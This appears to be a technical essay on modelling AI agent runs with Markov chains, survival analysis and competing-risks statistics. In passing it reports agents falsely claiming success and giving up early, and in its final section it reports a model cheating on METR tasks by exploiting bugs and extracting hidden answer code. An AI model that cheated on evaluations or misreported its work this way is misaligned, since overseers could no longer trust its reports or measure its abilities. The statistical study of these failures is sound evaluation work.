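The model is a Markov chain, so the next state depends only on the current one. An agent is as likely to recover from an error that has lasted fifty steps as from one that began a step ago. After a recovery, its risk of another error is the same as if it had never made one.

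An analyst can estimate the probabilities by counting. Suppose that in a certain log the agent began 1,000 steps in the working state and made an error at 30 of them. It began another 100 steps in error, recovered at 25 of these and failed terminally at 5. Then

q = 30/1,000 = 0.03

r = 25/100 = 0.25

b = 5/100 = 0.05

All thirty errors ended within the log, after 3.3 steps on average, and the agent recovered from 25 of them (83%). If an operator had stopped a run during an error, the erring steps up to that point would still count in the denominators of r and b, but that error would add no recovery or failure.

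Every run starts out working. After one step, the agent is working with probability 0.97 and in error with probability 0.03. There are two ways for it to be working after the second step. It may have made no error at all (0.97 × 0.97), or it may have made one and recovered immediately (0.03 × 0.25), and together these give 0.9484. The probability of being in error is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.0501, and the probability of having failed is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. Repeating this calculation N times amounts to

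p(N) = p(0) × K^N

where p(N) is the row of three probabilities after step N.

| After step | Working | Erring | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.580 | 0.059 | 0.361 |
| 100, if r were 0 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.890 |

With recovery, the probability of surviving 100 steps is about 0.64, and the probability of being in the working state at that point is 0.58. Without recovery, these probabilities are about 0.11 and 0.05. Wang and colleagues chose these values of q, r and b as an illustration rather than estimating them from agents. The 0.048 in the last row is the probability of getting through 100 steps without any error, so it equals p^N from the simplest model. About 95% of runs therefore have at least one error, but fewer than 9% are in error at any one step.

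The hazard of terminal failure is zero at the first step and 0.15% at the second. It soon levels off at about 0.46% per step, because by then roughly 9% of surviving runs are in the erring state and 5% of those fail at each step.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate, but they base this on comparing r = 0.25 with no recovery. Starting from r = 0.25, doubling r raises survival at step 100 from 64% to 77%, while halving either q or b raises it to 79%. An engineer choosing between fewer errors, more repairs and less harmful errors would therefore need to know which is easiest to achieve.

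The estimate of b is also based on only five failures. Even if every step were an independent observation, the 95% interval for b would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. With q and r held fixed, survival at step 100 would then be between 42% and 85%.

### The Aalen–Johansen estimator

The chain uses the same probabilities at every step. A real agent may err more often as its context fills up, or recover less often late in a task when there is more damage to undo. The Aalen–Johansen estimator allows for such changes by using a separate matrix T(s) for each step s. The entry for moving from state i to state j is the share of runs in state i just before the step that made this move. The state probabilities are then

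p(t) = p(0) × T(1) × T(2) × … × T(t)

*Multi-state models and competing risks* (Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson, 2024) shows that this product reduces to the Kaplan–Meier curve if there are only two states, alive and dead.

An example with ten runs shows how the estimator deals with censoring. At step 1, two of the ten runs go into error. An operator then stops three of the eight working runs, which leaves these counts:

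| Step | Working before | New errors | Erring before | Recoveries | Terminal failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After step 1, the probabilities are 80% working and 20% erring. At step 2, four-fifths of the working runs keep working and half of the erring ones recover, so the probability of working is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. The other 26% are in error, and half of these fail at step 3. The final estimate is 74% working, 13% erring and 13% failed. Leaving out the three stopped runs would give 71%, 14% and 14%, while counting them as still working would give 80%, 10% and 10%.

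The calculation assumes that the five working runs still under observation are representative of the three that the operator stopped. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2006), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, explain when such an assumption fails in medicine. It is usually safe if observation stops because the study ends. But the survival estimate will be too low if healthy patients drop out because they no longer feel they need care, and too high if patients leave because they are too ill to continue. For agents, a step limit resembles the end of a study, a user closing a session when the agent has nearly finished resembles a healthy patient dropping out, and an operator stopping a struggling agent resembles a patient leaving because of illness.

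A multistate model can partly correct this problem because it compares a stopped run only with other runs in the same state. If an operator stops erring runs more often than working ones but picks among the erring runs at random, the estimate is still sound under the Markov assumption. A Kaplan–Meier curve for terminal failure would be too high, because it treats all surviving runs alike. If the operator picks the erring runs that look least likely to recover, neither method gives a correct estimate.

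For the software, the analyst writes each period in a state as a separate row. The two vending machine runs would look like this, measured in messages:

| Run | State | From | To | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Working | 0 | 245 | Error |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Erring | 245 | 1,081 | Recovery |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Working | 1,081 | 2,000 | Censored at the message limit |
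| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Working | 0 | 190 | Error |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Erring | 190 | 1,076 | Terminal failure |

The table lists the Sonnet run as in error until it ended, because an analyst should be able to date each move between states using only what has happened up to that point. In hindsight, the run had failed once the agent refused to continue at message 391.

Rows of this kind can also begin partway through a run. If an operator starts logging at step 200, the run should count only from step 200, because the operator would never have logged it if it had failed earlier. Gaps in the middle of a record are a bigger problem, because Therneau and colleagues' software doesn't accept them and the method requires the exact time of each move between states. If an annotator looks only at every tenth step, the log will miss an error that lasts from step 32 to step 36, and both the error rate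 and the recovery rate will be too low.

The curve for a temporary state such as error can fall as well as rise, because it shows how many runs are in that state at a given time rather than how many have ever been in it. Therneau and colleagues describe 1,384 patients with a blood condition that can turn malignant. It did so in 115 of them (8%), but most of those 115 died within a year, so the proportion living with the malignancy rarely rose above 2%. An operator can use the number of agent runs in error at a given moment to judge how many people need to be on hand to help, but that number greatly understates how many runs will go wrong at some point.

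### Success as a second ending

The three-state chain has no way for an agent to finish its work, which may suit an agent in a permanent role but not one with a task. Suppose that the log covers 25 runs and that the agent completed its task at 20 of the 1,000 working steps. Success then becomes a second absorbing state, and these are the counts:

| From | To working | To erring | To success | To failed | Total |
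|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 950 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Erring | 25 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 100 |

The estimates of q, r and b don't change, but the forecast does. By step 100, 72% of runs have succeeded, 18% have failed and 10% are still going, compared with 36% failed by then in the three-state chain. The 18% figure applies to an agent that stops when its task is done, and the 36% figure to one that always has more work to do.

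Eventually 80% of runs succeed and 20% fail, matching the 20 successes and 5 failures in the log. If the agent never recovered from errors, only 40% would succeed, because at each step a working agent has a 2% chance of finishing and a 3% chance of making an error.

### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a chain of this kind to agent logs. The chain ends in success or failure, and nobody has to define the states in between. The program describes each step by a list of numbers, which can come either from simple features, such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry, or from a language model's encoding of the agent's written reasoning. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and the program chooses the number of groups that gives the clearest separation between them. Typical groups are planning, tool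 calls, retries and waiting.

Next the program counts the moves between groups and from each group to success or failure. It adds one to every count so that a move nobody has seen yet doesn't get a probability of zero. With m groups and two endings, the estimated probability of moving from group i to group j is

(number of moves from i to j + 1) / (number of moves from i + m + 2)

In the log above, the extra counts give the agent a 0.1% chance of failing directly from the working state at each step, although this never happened. They also lower the estimated success rate from 80% to 77%. The effect is larger for groups with little data. For the waiting state of one simulated agent, the paper reports a 5.7% chance of success at the next step, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 15.3%. Those figures match a single success in 27 moves, which would be 3.7% without the extra counts.

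The paper's main tool for forecasting is the fundamental matrix. If Q holds the probabilities of moving among the unfinished states, then

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of steps that a run will spend in one state, given the state it is in now. With the unsmoothed counts from the log:

| Run is now | Expected working steps | Expected erring steps | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
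|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 40 | 4 | 40 × 0.02 = 80% | 4 × 0.05 = 20% |
| Erring | 33.3 | 6.7 | 33.3 × 0.02 = 67% | 6.7 × 0.05 = 33% |

An agent in error will recover from that error 83% of the time but will complete its task only 67% of the time, because it may make further errors afterwards. The matrix also gives the chance of success within a limit of d steps. If w lists the chance of finishing from each state at the next step, this is the entry for the starting state in

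R(d) = (I − Q^d) × N × w

The paper relates this model to two common scores for repeated attempts. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If R is the chance that a single attempt eventually succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)^k

pass^k = R^k

With R = 80% and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. But these formulas assume every attempt has unlimited steps. With a limit of 100 steps, R in the example falls to 72% and pass^5 to 20%, so a benchmark with a step limit should use R(d) instead of R.

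Independence is also doubtful when the agent repeats the same task. If it always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and never at the rest, pass@k and pass^k are both 80%. The paper proves that such differences between tasks can only raise pass^k and lower pass@k compared with the formulas. It suggests using the gap between the observed pass^k and R^k as a sign that attempts are not independent.

### What the fit tests can detect

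TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The first compares the chain with one in which the next state depends on the previous state as well as the present one. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses only successful runs and compares their times to success with those the chain predicts.

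In the paper's simulations, both tests accepted all 30 sets of runs from a true Markov chain. In another 15 sets, the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. The first test rejected all 15 of these sets, and the second rejected none. A chain can therefore predict the timing of success well and still be wrong about the sequence of states leading to it.

For the main validation, the paper simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half of each design's runs and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the designs' largest errors was 4.8 points. With 200 runs in each half, chance alone could produce gaps of that size.

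The simulated runs all came from Markov chains, so the result shows that the program can recover such a chain when one exists. As the paper acknowledges, it does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains. Testing that on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, or on τ-bench, where they serve simulated customers, would require consistent descriptions of each step, and the paper leaves such tests for later. As an illustration, the paper also ranks the seven designs by eventual success and lists a rate of 5.8% for an agent called ReAct. But the exit probabilities it gives elsewhere for ReAct's states imply a success rate of at least 29%, so the two sets of figures must come from different chains.

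The groups are also poorly suited to measuring recovery, because they describe what the agent is doing and give little indication of whether it is in error. An agent that has misread a delivery date may make ordinary tool calls for the next twenty steps, and the program will put them in the same group as tool calls from an agent with the right date. Retries and error codes reveal some errors, but mainly those that the agent or its software has already noticed.

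### Why a constant recovery rate fails

On the desktop tasks in ReInBench, half of the recoveries took no more than two steps, but the longest took 78. A constant recovery rate would almost never produce both. A median of two steps requires each error to have at least a 29% chance of ending at each step. At 29%, an error would last 78 steps or more about once in 400 billion cases, and the longest of the 659 recoveries would typically take about 20 steps. Differences between the three models don't explain the long recovery, because each had a median of two steps. Step limits don't explain it either, because they make the observed recoveries shorter.

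A mixture of easy and hard errors fits much better. Suppose that agents have a 50% chance per step of recovering from nine-tenths of their errors, and a 6% chance for the rest. The median is still two steps, but a 78-step recovery among 659 would no longer be surprising. The average chance of recovery now falls with time:

| Steps already spent in error | Chance of recovery at the next step |
|---|---|
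| 0 | 46% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 7% |

An operator relying on a constant recovery rate would therefore be too pessimistic about new errors and far too optimistic about old ones. TraceToChain's first test might detect that recovery is less likely after the first step in error. But it looks back only one step, so it can't distinguish an error that has lasted three steps from one that has lasted sixty. A more direct check is to calculate the recovery rate separately for errors of different ages.

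The Aalen–Johansen estimator is more robust than the three-state chain because its probabilities for a run that has just started remain valid without the Markov assumption, as long as the decision to stop a run doesn't depend on how it is going. Forecasts from the middle of a run still need the assumption, because the estimator applies the same recovery rates to a run in error since step 10 as to one that entered error at step 49.

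The analyst can avoid this by taking only the runs that are in error at step 50 and following them from there, a method called landmarking. Landmarking shrinks the sample. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* reduces this loss by restricting the sample only for moves where history matters and using all the runs for the rest. For example, if a run's past affects its chance of recovery but not its chance of making a new error, the error rate can still be estimated from all the runs.

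### Recovery rates that depend on time in error

A semi-Markov model lets the chance of leaving a state depend on how long the run has been in it. In place of a single r, the model has a recovery rate for each age k of an error:

r(k) = (errors from which the agent recovers at their kth step) / (errors that last at least until their kth step)

The terminal rate b(k) has the same denominator. An Aalen–Johansen estimate can't show this pattern, because its rates depend on the number of steps since the run began. An operator needs the semi-Markov rates to decide when to stop waiting for an agent to correct itself.

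Such a model needs a reliable start and end for every error, including errors the agent never repaired. If annotators date the start of an error to the first visible sign, a hidden error will seem younger than it is, and r(k) will mix errors of different ages. The estimates for old errors would also be very uncertain, because in the mixture above only about 36 of 659 errors would last more than ten steps and about six more than forty. An analyst could combine all ages above ten steps, or assume r(k) follows a smooth curve.

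Three states are no longer enough for the matrix calculation, because the erring row changes with the age of the error. One solution is to split the erring state into "first step in error", "second step in error" and so on, with a last state for all older errors. A run that doesn't recover or fail moves to the next of these states. The expanded model is a Markov chain again, so all the earlier formulas apply to it.

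### Mixtures of runs

A falling recovery rate has two possible causes. An error may become harder to repair as time passes, for instance because the agent builds more pages in the wrong folder. Or, as in the mixture above, each error may stay as hard to repair as it was, but the agent repairs the easy ones first and the hard ones remain. In the first case, help should come early. In the second, an operator can wait a few steps to see which errors need help without making any of them harder to repair. An operator can't tell from the durations alone which case applies, but researchers could find out by saving the agent's state at several points after the same error and restarting it many times from each.

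Whole runs may also differ from one another, as frailty models assume. A mixture of Markov chains gives each type of run its own transition matrix. Suppose that half of the runs make errors at 1% of working steps and half at 5%, with r and b as before. A single chain with an error rate of 3% gives 64% survival at step 100, fairly close to the mixture's 67%. At step 400, the single chain gives 16% and the mixture 29%, because most of the surviving runs in the mixture have the lower error rate. A chain that fits well over the first 100 steps may therefore predict survival poorly in much longer runs.

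Fitting a mixture requires several errors per run or several runs on each task, because one error is little evidence of a run's type. Even then, the analyst partly chooses the number of types, and a type that appears in only a few runs may not be real.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

All these models require the analyst to know when a run is in error. Annotators can often work this out afterwards, but an operator watching a live run usually can't. In the failed question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the final failure came a median of 5.5 steps and a mean of 17.9 steps after the fault that caused it, and in one run the gap was 126 steps. The median gap was about two-thirds of the run's length.

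A hidden Markov model treats the true state as unknown and estimates it from signs such as error messages, failed tests and repeated actions. It has the same matrix of moves as before, together with the probability of each sign in each state. Suppose that an unexpected tool result appears at 40% of the steps when the agent is in error and at 2% of the steps when it is working. Before any sign, a run that has not failed has a 9% chance of being in error. If an unexpected result appears, the chance rises to

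(0.09 × 0.40) / (0.09 × 0.40 + 0.91 × 0.02) = 66%

If none appears, it falls to about 6%. At the next step, the model first uses the matrix to allow for new errors and recoveries, then updates the estimate in the same way.

The accuracy of a hidden Markov model's estimate depends on how well the observed signs distinguish working from erring. A sign that is equally common in both states doesn't change the estimate. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. GPT-5 got no error messages while it wrote its web pages in the wrong folder, so a model that relied on error messages would have given an increasing probability to the working state.

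A model fitted to unlabelled logs may also find a hidden state unrelated to errors. If tool results are often unexpected during a difficult part of the task, the hidden state may correspond to that part instead. Some runs therefore need human labels to show what the hidden state represents. Language models can't yet supply these labels reliably. Wang and colleagues report that on TRAVERSE, a collection of 2,518 human-annotated runs, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

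If people have labelled when the agent noticed each error, as they have for many errors in ReInBench, the analyst can split the erring state into unnoticed and noticed errors and estimate a rate for each transition between states. The rates would show whether the agent mostly fails to notice its errors or mostly fails to repair the ones it has noticed. A better monitor could help with the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy.

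## Separating the different ways a run can end

The chain with two absorbing states put every unsuccessful run into the same failed state. That is enough to forecast how many runs will fail, but it doesn't help an operator decide what to do about them. An agent that wrongly reports success needs someone to check its work, while an agent that gives up too early may only need a message telling it to continue. Statisticians call such endings competing risks when the first to occur prevents the others. Recovery and terminal failure were already competing risks for a run in the erring state.

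### Six endings

| Ending | What happens | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | A test or a person confirms that the task is done | Competing event |
| False claim of success | The agent reports success and stops, but the check fails | Competing event |
| Giving up | The agent stops without claiming success | Competing event |
| Irreversible damage | The agent breaks a requirement in a way that nobody can undo | Competing event |
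| Infrastructure crash | The software or a service around the agent stops the run | Censoring if the crash had nothing to do with how the run was going, otherwise a competing event |
| Step limit | The run uses up its allowance | Censoring if the limit was fixed in advance and the question is about longer runs, otherwise a competing event |

Each run must have exactly one recorded ending, even when two apply. For example, an agent that pays an invoice twice and then reports success has done irreversible damage and also made a false claim. The first event should count, so this run ends at the second payment even though the agent keeps working. An analyst who looks only at the agent's last message will record the wrong ending and date it too late.

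False claims can be hard to detect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the push did not update it. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved.

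Giving up is easier to see. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent using the model qwen3.7-max that was assigned a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis. It then announced that it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction. It had run no experiments and scored zero. This ending was terminal only because no user was there to tell it to continue, as one could have in an ordinary chat.

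Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, recorded how 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld ended. Their agent, which used qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 and failed 71. In the failed runs, it falsely claimed success 64 times, reached the 100-step limit six times and was stopped once by the provider's content filter. It never admitted failure in those runs. The agent also refused 20 tasks, all of which were impossible, so a log should distinguish giving up on a feasible task from declining an impossible one.

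A much smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reached the step limit in 147 runs on the same tasks, and 15 of those runs still passed the final check. The other 132 make up about 54% of its failures, compared with 8% for the stronger agent. A higher limit could have prevented at most six of the stronger agent's failures, but might have prevented many more of the small model's.

### When a step limit counts as censoring

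A limit that is fixed in advance and is the same for every run doesn't bias the hazard at earlier steps, because every unfinished run is still under observation at those steps. Stopping must also be unrelated to how a run is going, but *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) requires this only among runs on the same task, so the limit can differ between tasks.

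Any conclusion about what would have happened after the limit depends on an assumption about the runs that reached it. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed, 10 fail and 30 reach the limit. Leaving out the 30 gives a success rate of 86%, and so does assuming that they would eventually have succeeded and failed in the same proportions as the others. But if all 30 agents were stuck in loops, none would have finished however long they ran, and the correct rate is 60%. A looping agent has in effect already failed, and treating its run as censored hides the failure. If users will face the same limit, the analyst doesn't need to guess and can treat reaching the limit as a competing event that ends 30% of runs without a result.

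The small model's results suggest that runs that reach the limit differ from the rest. About 10% of them passed the final check, compared with about 47% of its other runs. Harder tasks may account for part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the usual link between long runs and failure reversed after controlling for task difficulty. Runs that reach the limit should therefore be compared with other runs on the same task.

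A limit on cost or clock time can cause bias even if it is the same for every run. In *RestoreBench* (2026), agents try to repair a simulated power grid with a limited number of maneuvers, and the benchmark records running out of maneuvers separately from running out of time. An agent that deliberates for a long time before each maneuver will reach the time limit after only a few maneuvers. If an analyst measured time in maneuvers, these runs would be censored early because of the agent's own behavior, which violates the assumption of independent censoring.

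Some runs reach the limit after the agent has done the task. Four attempts by Claude Opus in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, had succeeded when they ran into a limit. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving around. Whether those 201 episodes count as successes or unfinished runs depends on whether success requires the report. If the log records both steps, the analyst can use either definition and check whether the agent undid its work in between.

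Researchers can ensure that censoring is independent by choosing the cut-offs themselves. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), runs can continue past the point where the user's own run stopped, up to a time that the researchers' program draws from a known distribution. An analysis can then correct for the known chance of stopping at any point.

### Crashes in Who&When

Crashes raise the same question of independence, and they may be common. Who&When is a public collection of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Its 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that in 26 of these 58 runs (45%), the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding script then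 printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In the collection's labels, the orchestrator is at fault for four of those 25 failures and another agent for 21.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such runs separately from agent errors, but it is less clear whether analysts can treat them as censored. A power cut would interrupt good and bad runs alike, whereas a content filter responds to text, and an agent that has strayed onto irrelevant web pages may be more likely to trigger it. Raghu and colleagues treat a stop as informative when it happens because software can't parse the agent's output, presumably because the agent helped to cause it. Analysts can't use Who&When to determine whether stops caused by the filter are also informative, because it contains no successful runs and so doesn't show how often the filter interrupts runs in general.

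### Cause-specific hazard and cumulative incidence

Let T be the step at which a run ends and D the way it ends. The cause-specific hazard of ending k is the probability that a run still going ends in that way at the next step:

h_k(t) = P(T = t and D = k, given T ≥ t)

The probability S(t) that a run is still going after step t is the same product as for a single event, but with the total hazard h(s) = h₁(s) + h₂(s) + … replacing the single event's hazard at each step s.

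The cumulative incidence is the probability that a run has ended in way k by step t:

F_k(t) = sum over steps s ≤ t of S(s − 1) × h_k(s)

Each term is the chance that a run reaches step s and ends there in way k. The cumulative incidences of all the endings, plus S(t), add up to 1.

Suppose that at every step a run has a 2% chance of success and a 1% chance of derailment, meaning here any terminal failure. The total hazard is 0.03, so the probability of still going after 100 steps is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. One-third of the runs that have ended did so through derailment, because it accounts for one-third of the total hazard. By step 100, then:

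F_derailment(100) = (0.01/0.03) × (1 − 0.048) = 32%

F_success(100) = (0.02/0.03) × (1 − 0.048) = 63%

An analyst might instead draw a Kaplan–Meier curve for derailment and treat each success as censored. The curve falls by 1% at every step, so it implies that 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of runs have derailed by step 100. (The share of successes is also 63%, by coincidence.) The same method applied to success, with derailments censored, gives 87%, so the two supposed probabilities add up to 150%.

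The error comes from the runs that have already succeeded. Out of 1,000 runs, about 218 are still going after 50 steps, so about two will derail at the next step. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that successful runs remain as likely to derail as the others, so it treats 605 runs as still going and expects six to derail. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026) write in *The Loss or the Architecture?* that this method estimates the risk in a world without the other causes, and so overstates the actual risk.

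The probability of derailment also depends on how fast the agent succeeds. If an improved agent succeeds at 4% of steps and still derails at 1%, the probability that it eventually derails falls from one-third (0.01/0.03) to one-fifth (0.01/0.05). Its risk of derailing at each step is the same, but it finishes sooner and so has less time to derail. The Kaplan–Meier figure for step 100 would still be 63%.

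An agent can have a higher derailment hazard than another and still be less likely to derail eventually. If a faster but more careless agent succeeds at 6% of steps and derails at 1.5%, its derailment hazard is 50% higher than the original agent's, yet only 20% of its runs eventually derail. An operator who pays for each derailed run would prefer the careless agent, but one who gives the agent a new task whenever it finishes would prefer the original, because the careless agent derails more often per step.

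*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes using these formulas for loss of control. It treats approved completion, safe stopping and action outside the permitted scope as competing endings. It treats an exhausted budget as censoring only if the budget's size was fixed by design.

### The Fine–Gray model

Analysts often want to know how a condition, such as a new model version, changes the probability of one ending. They can fit a Cox regression to each cause-specific hazard, but the coefficient for derailment alone doesn't answer the question, as the improved agent shows. They have to combine the regressions for all the endings. Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*, offered a regression that applies to the cumulative incidence directly. It uses a quantity called the subdistribution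 hazard:

λ₁(t) = P(T = t and D = 1, given that the run has not ended in way 1 before t)

F₁(t) = 1 − [1 − λ₁(1)] × [1 − λ₁(2)] × … × [1 − λ₁(t)]

The denominator of the subdistribution hazard for derailment includes every run that has not derailed, even if it has already ended in another way. A run that succeeded at step 10 is therefore still counted at step 90, although it can no longer derail. In the example with 1,000 runs, about 48 are still going after 100 steps, 635 have succeeded and 317 have derailed. About 0.48 derailments are expected at the next step. Dividing by the 48 runs still going gives a cause-specific hazard of 1%, while dividing by the 683 runs that have not derailed gives a subdistribution hazard of 0.07%. Successful runs should stay in the denominator when the hazard is used to calculate cumulative incidence, because cumulative incidence is a share of all the runs that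 started.

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, connect the two hazards by a reduction factor r(t), the proportion of runs in the larger denominator that are still going:

λ₁(t) = r(t) × h₁(t)

In the example r starts at 1 and falls to 0.07 after 100 steps. The Fine–Gray model then assumes that a condition x multiplies the subdistribution hazard by the same factor at every step:

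λ₁(t, given x) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx)

A positive β means that the condition raises the probability of this ending by every step, and a negative β means that it lowers it. The size of the coefficient is harder to interpret. Compare the agent that succeeds at 4% of steps with the one that succeeds at 2%:

| Quantity | Ratio, faster agent to slower |
|---|---|
| Derailment hazard among runs still going | 1.00 |
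| Constant subdistribution hazard ratio that matches the eventual probabilities | 0.55 |
| Eventual probability of derailment | 0.60 |

The faster agent's derailment hazard is unchanged, so it would be wrong to read exp(β) = 0.55 as a 45% lower risk of derailing at each step and conclude that this agent makes fewer serious mistakes. The 0.55 isn't the ratio of the two probabilities either. The model also assumes that the ratio of the subdistribution hazards is constant, but here it is 1 at the first step, 0.32 at step 51 and 0.11 at step 101, so a fitted coefficient would be a kind of average that depends on how long the runs last. Putter and colleagues point out that cause-specific and subdistribution hazards typically can't both have constant ratios.

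The Fine–Gray model is also better suited to forecasts for new runs than to decisions about a run in progress. At step 50 an operator can see that a run is still going, but the subdistribution hazard at that step is calculated over both runs that are still going and runs that have already ended in another way. The operator would need either the cause-specific hazards or a separate Fine–Gray model fitted only to runs that were still going at step 50.

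Cause-specific regressions are more useful to engineers trying to find out why agents derail, provided the engineers also look at success. The Fine–Gray model is a convenient summary for someone who only needs to predict how many runs will derail.

### What would happen without one of the endings

If an agent always has more work, success doesn't end its run. The 63% from the Kaplan–Meier curve is the right forecast for such an agent only if the runs that succeeded would have gone on to derail at the same rate as the others. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that data on how runs ended can't confirm this.

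One way to model competing causes is to assume that each subject has a separate potential time for every cause, which is when that cause would occur if no other existed. For an agent, Y₁ would be the step at which it derails if nothing else can end the run, and Y₂ the step at which it succeeds if nothing else can. The log records only the smaller of the two and which one it was. Tsiatis showed that a model with independent potential times can exactly reproduce any pattern of endings, so a good fit from such a model is no evidence that the causes are independent.

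In one version of his example, the two causes are related as follows:

P(Y₁ > t₁ and Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

If only the first cause existed, 37% of subjects would survive to time 10. An analyst who assumed independence would estimate 14%, even with unlimited data and correct calculations.

In the example, the logs set only wide limits on the share of runs that would derail by step 100 if success did not end a run. The share would be the observed 32% if none of the successful runs would have derailed by then, and 95% if all of them would have derailed immediately after succeeding. Assuming that success and derailment are independent gives 63%, and the data are equally compatible with all three figures. Runs that succeed early probably involve easier tasks, which would put the true share below 63%. But an agent that keeps working accumulates a longer context, which might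 make it more likely to derail.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on covariates make the potential times identifiable, but they include assumptions about how the covariates act. It's usually simpler to run an experiment that removes one of the endings. Researchers could give some agents more work after they succeed, much as Backlund and Petersson set the daily fee to zero to see what an agent would do if it couldn't go bankrupt. Researchers can estimate the cumulative incidence without such an experiment, because it describes runs in which every ending can still occur.

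### One ending in 84,540 runs

The largest survival analysis of agents so far, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, avoids these problems because it has only one ending to model. It adapts the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delayed gratification. Agents based on eight models could take one marshmallow at any time or wait 20 steps and receive two. They took the early reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or 16.6%. The study reports 17.6%, apparently as an average over its experimental conditions.

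The agents that waited succeeded, since they received the larger reward and their runs were over, but the study treats them as censored. This does not change the estimate because agents could succeed only at the last step, so no success removed a run while others could still claim early. One minus the Kaplan–Meier curve therefore equals the cumulative incidence of early claims. If agents could have succeeded at step 5, censoring them would have overstated the probability of an early claim.

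The regression results are also easier to interpret when a run can end in only one way. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65. Because a run can't end any other way before step 20, a higher hazard always means a higher probability of claiming.

The data could support a competing-risks analysis of the reasons agents gave for claiming. The study sorted 13,780 claims into seven types, including impulse (37.4%) and weighing costs against benefits (34.4%). Each of these two types occurred in about 6% of all runs, which is its cumulative incidence by step 20. Impulse made up 42.6% of claims in the first six steps but 16.0% in the last six. The hazard of an impulsive claim may have fallen, but the share would also shrink if the other hazards rose. An analyst could estimate the hazard at each step by dividing the number of impulsive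 claims by the number of agents still waiting. The result would describe the reasons agents wrote before claiming, which may not be what caused the claims.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of one ending can change a headline result enormously. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends on what happens to such runs:

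| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Are discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. METR's scale is task length rather than the step within a run, so this isn't strictly a survival analysis, but cheating still prevents the other endings from being observed. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it properly twice, fails without cheating twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are discarded and 80% if they count as successes.

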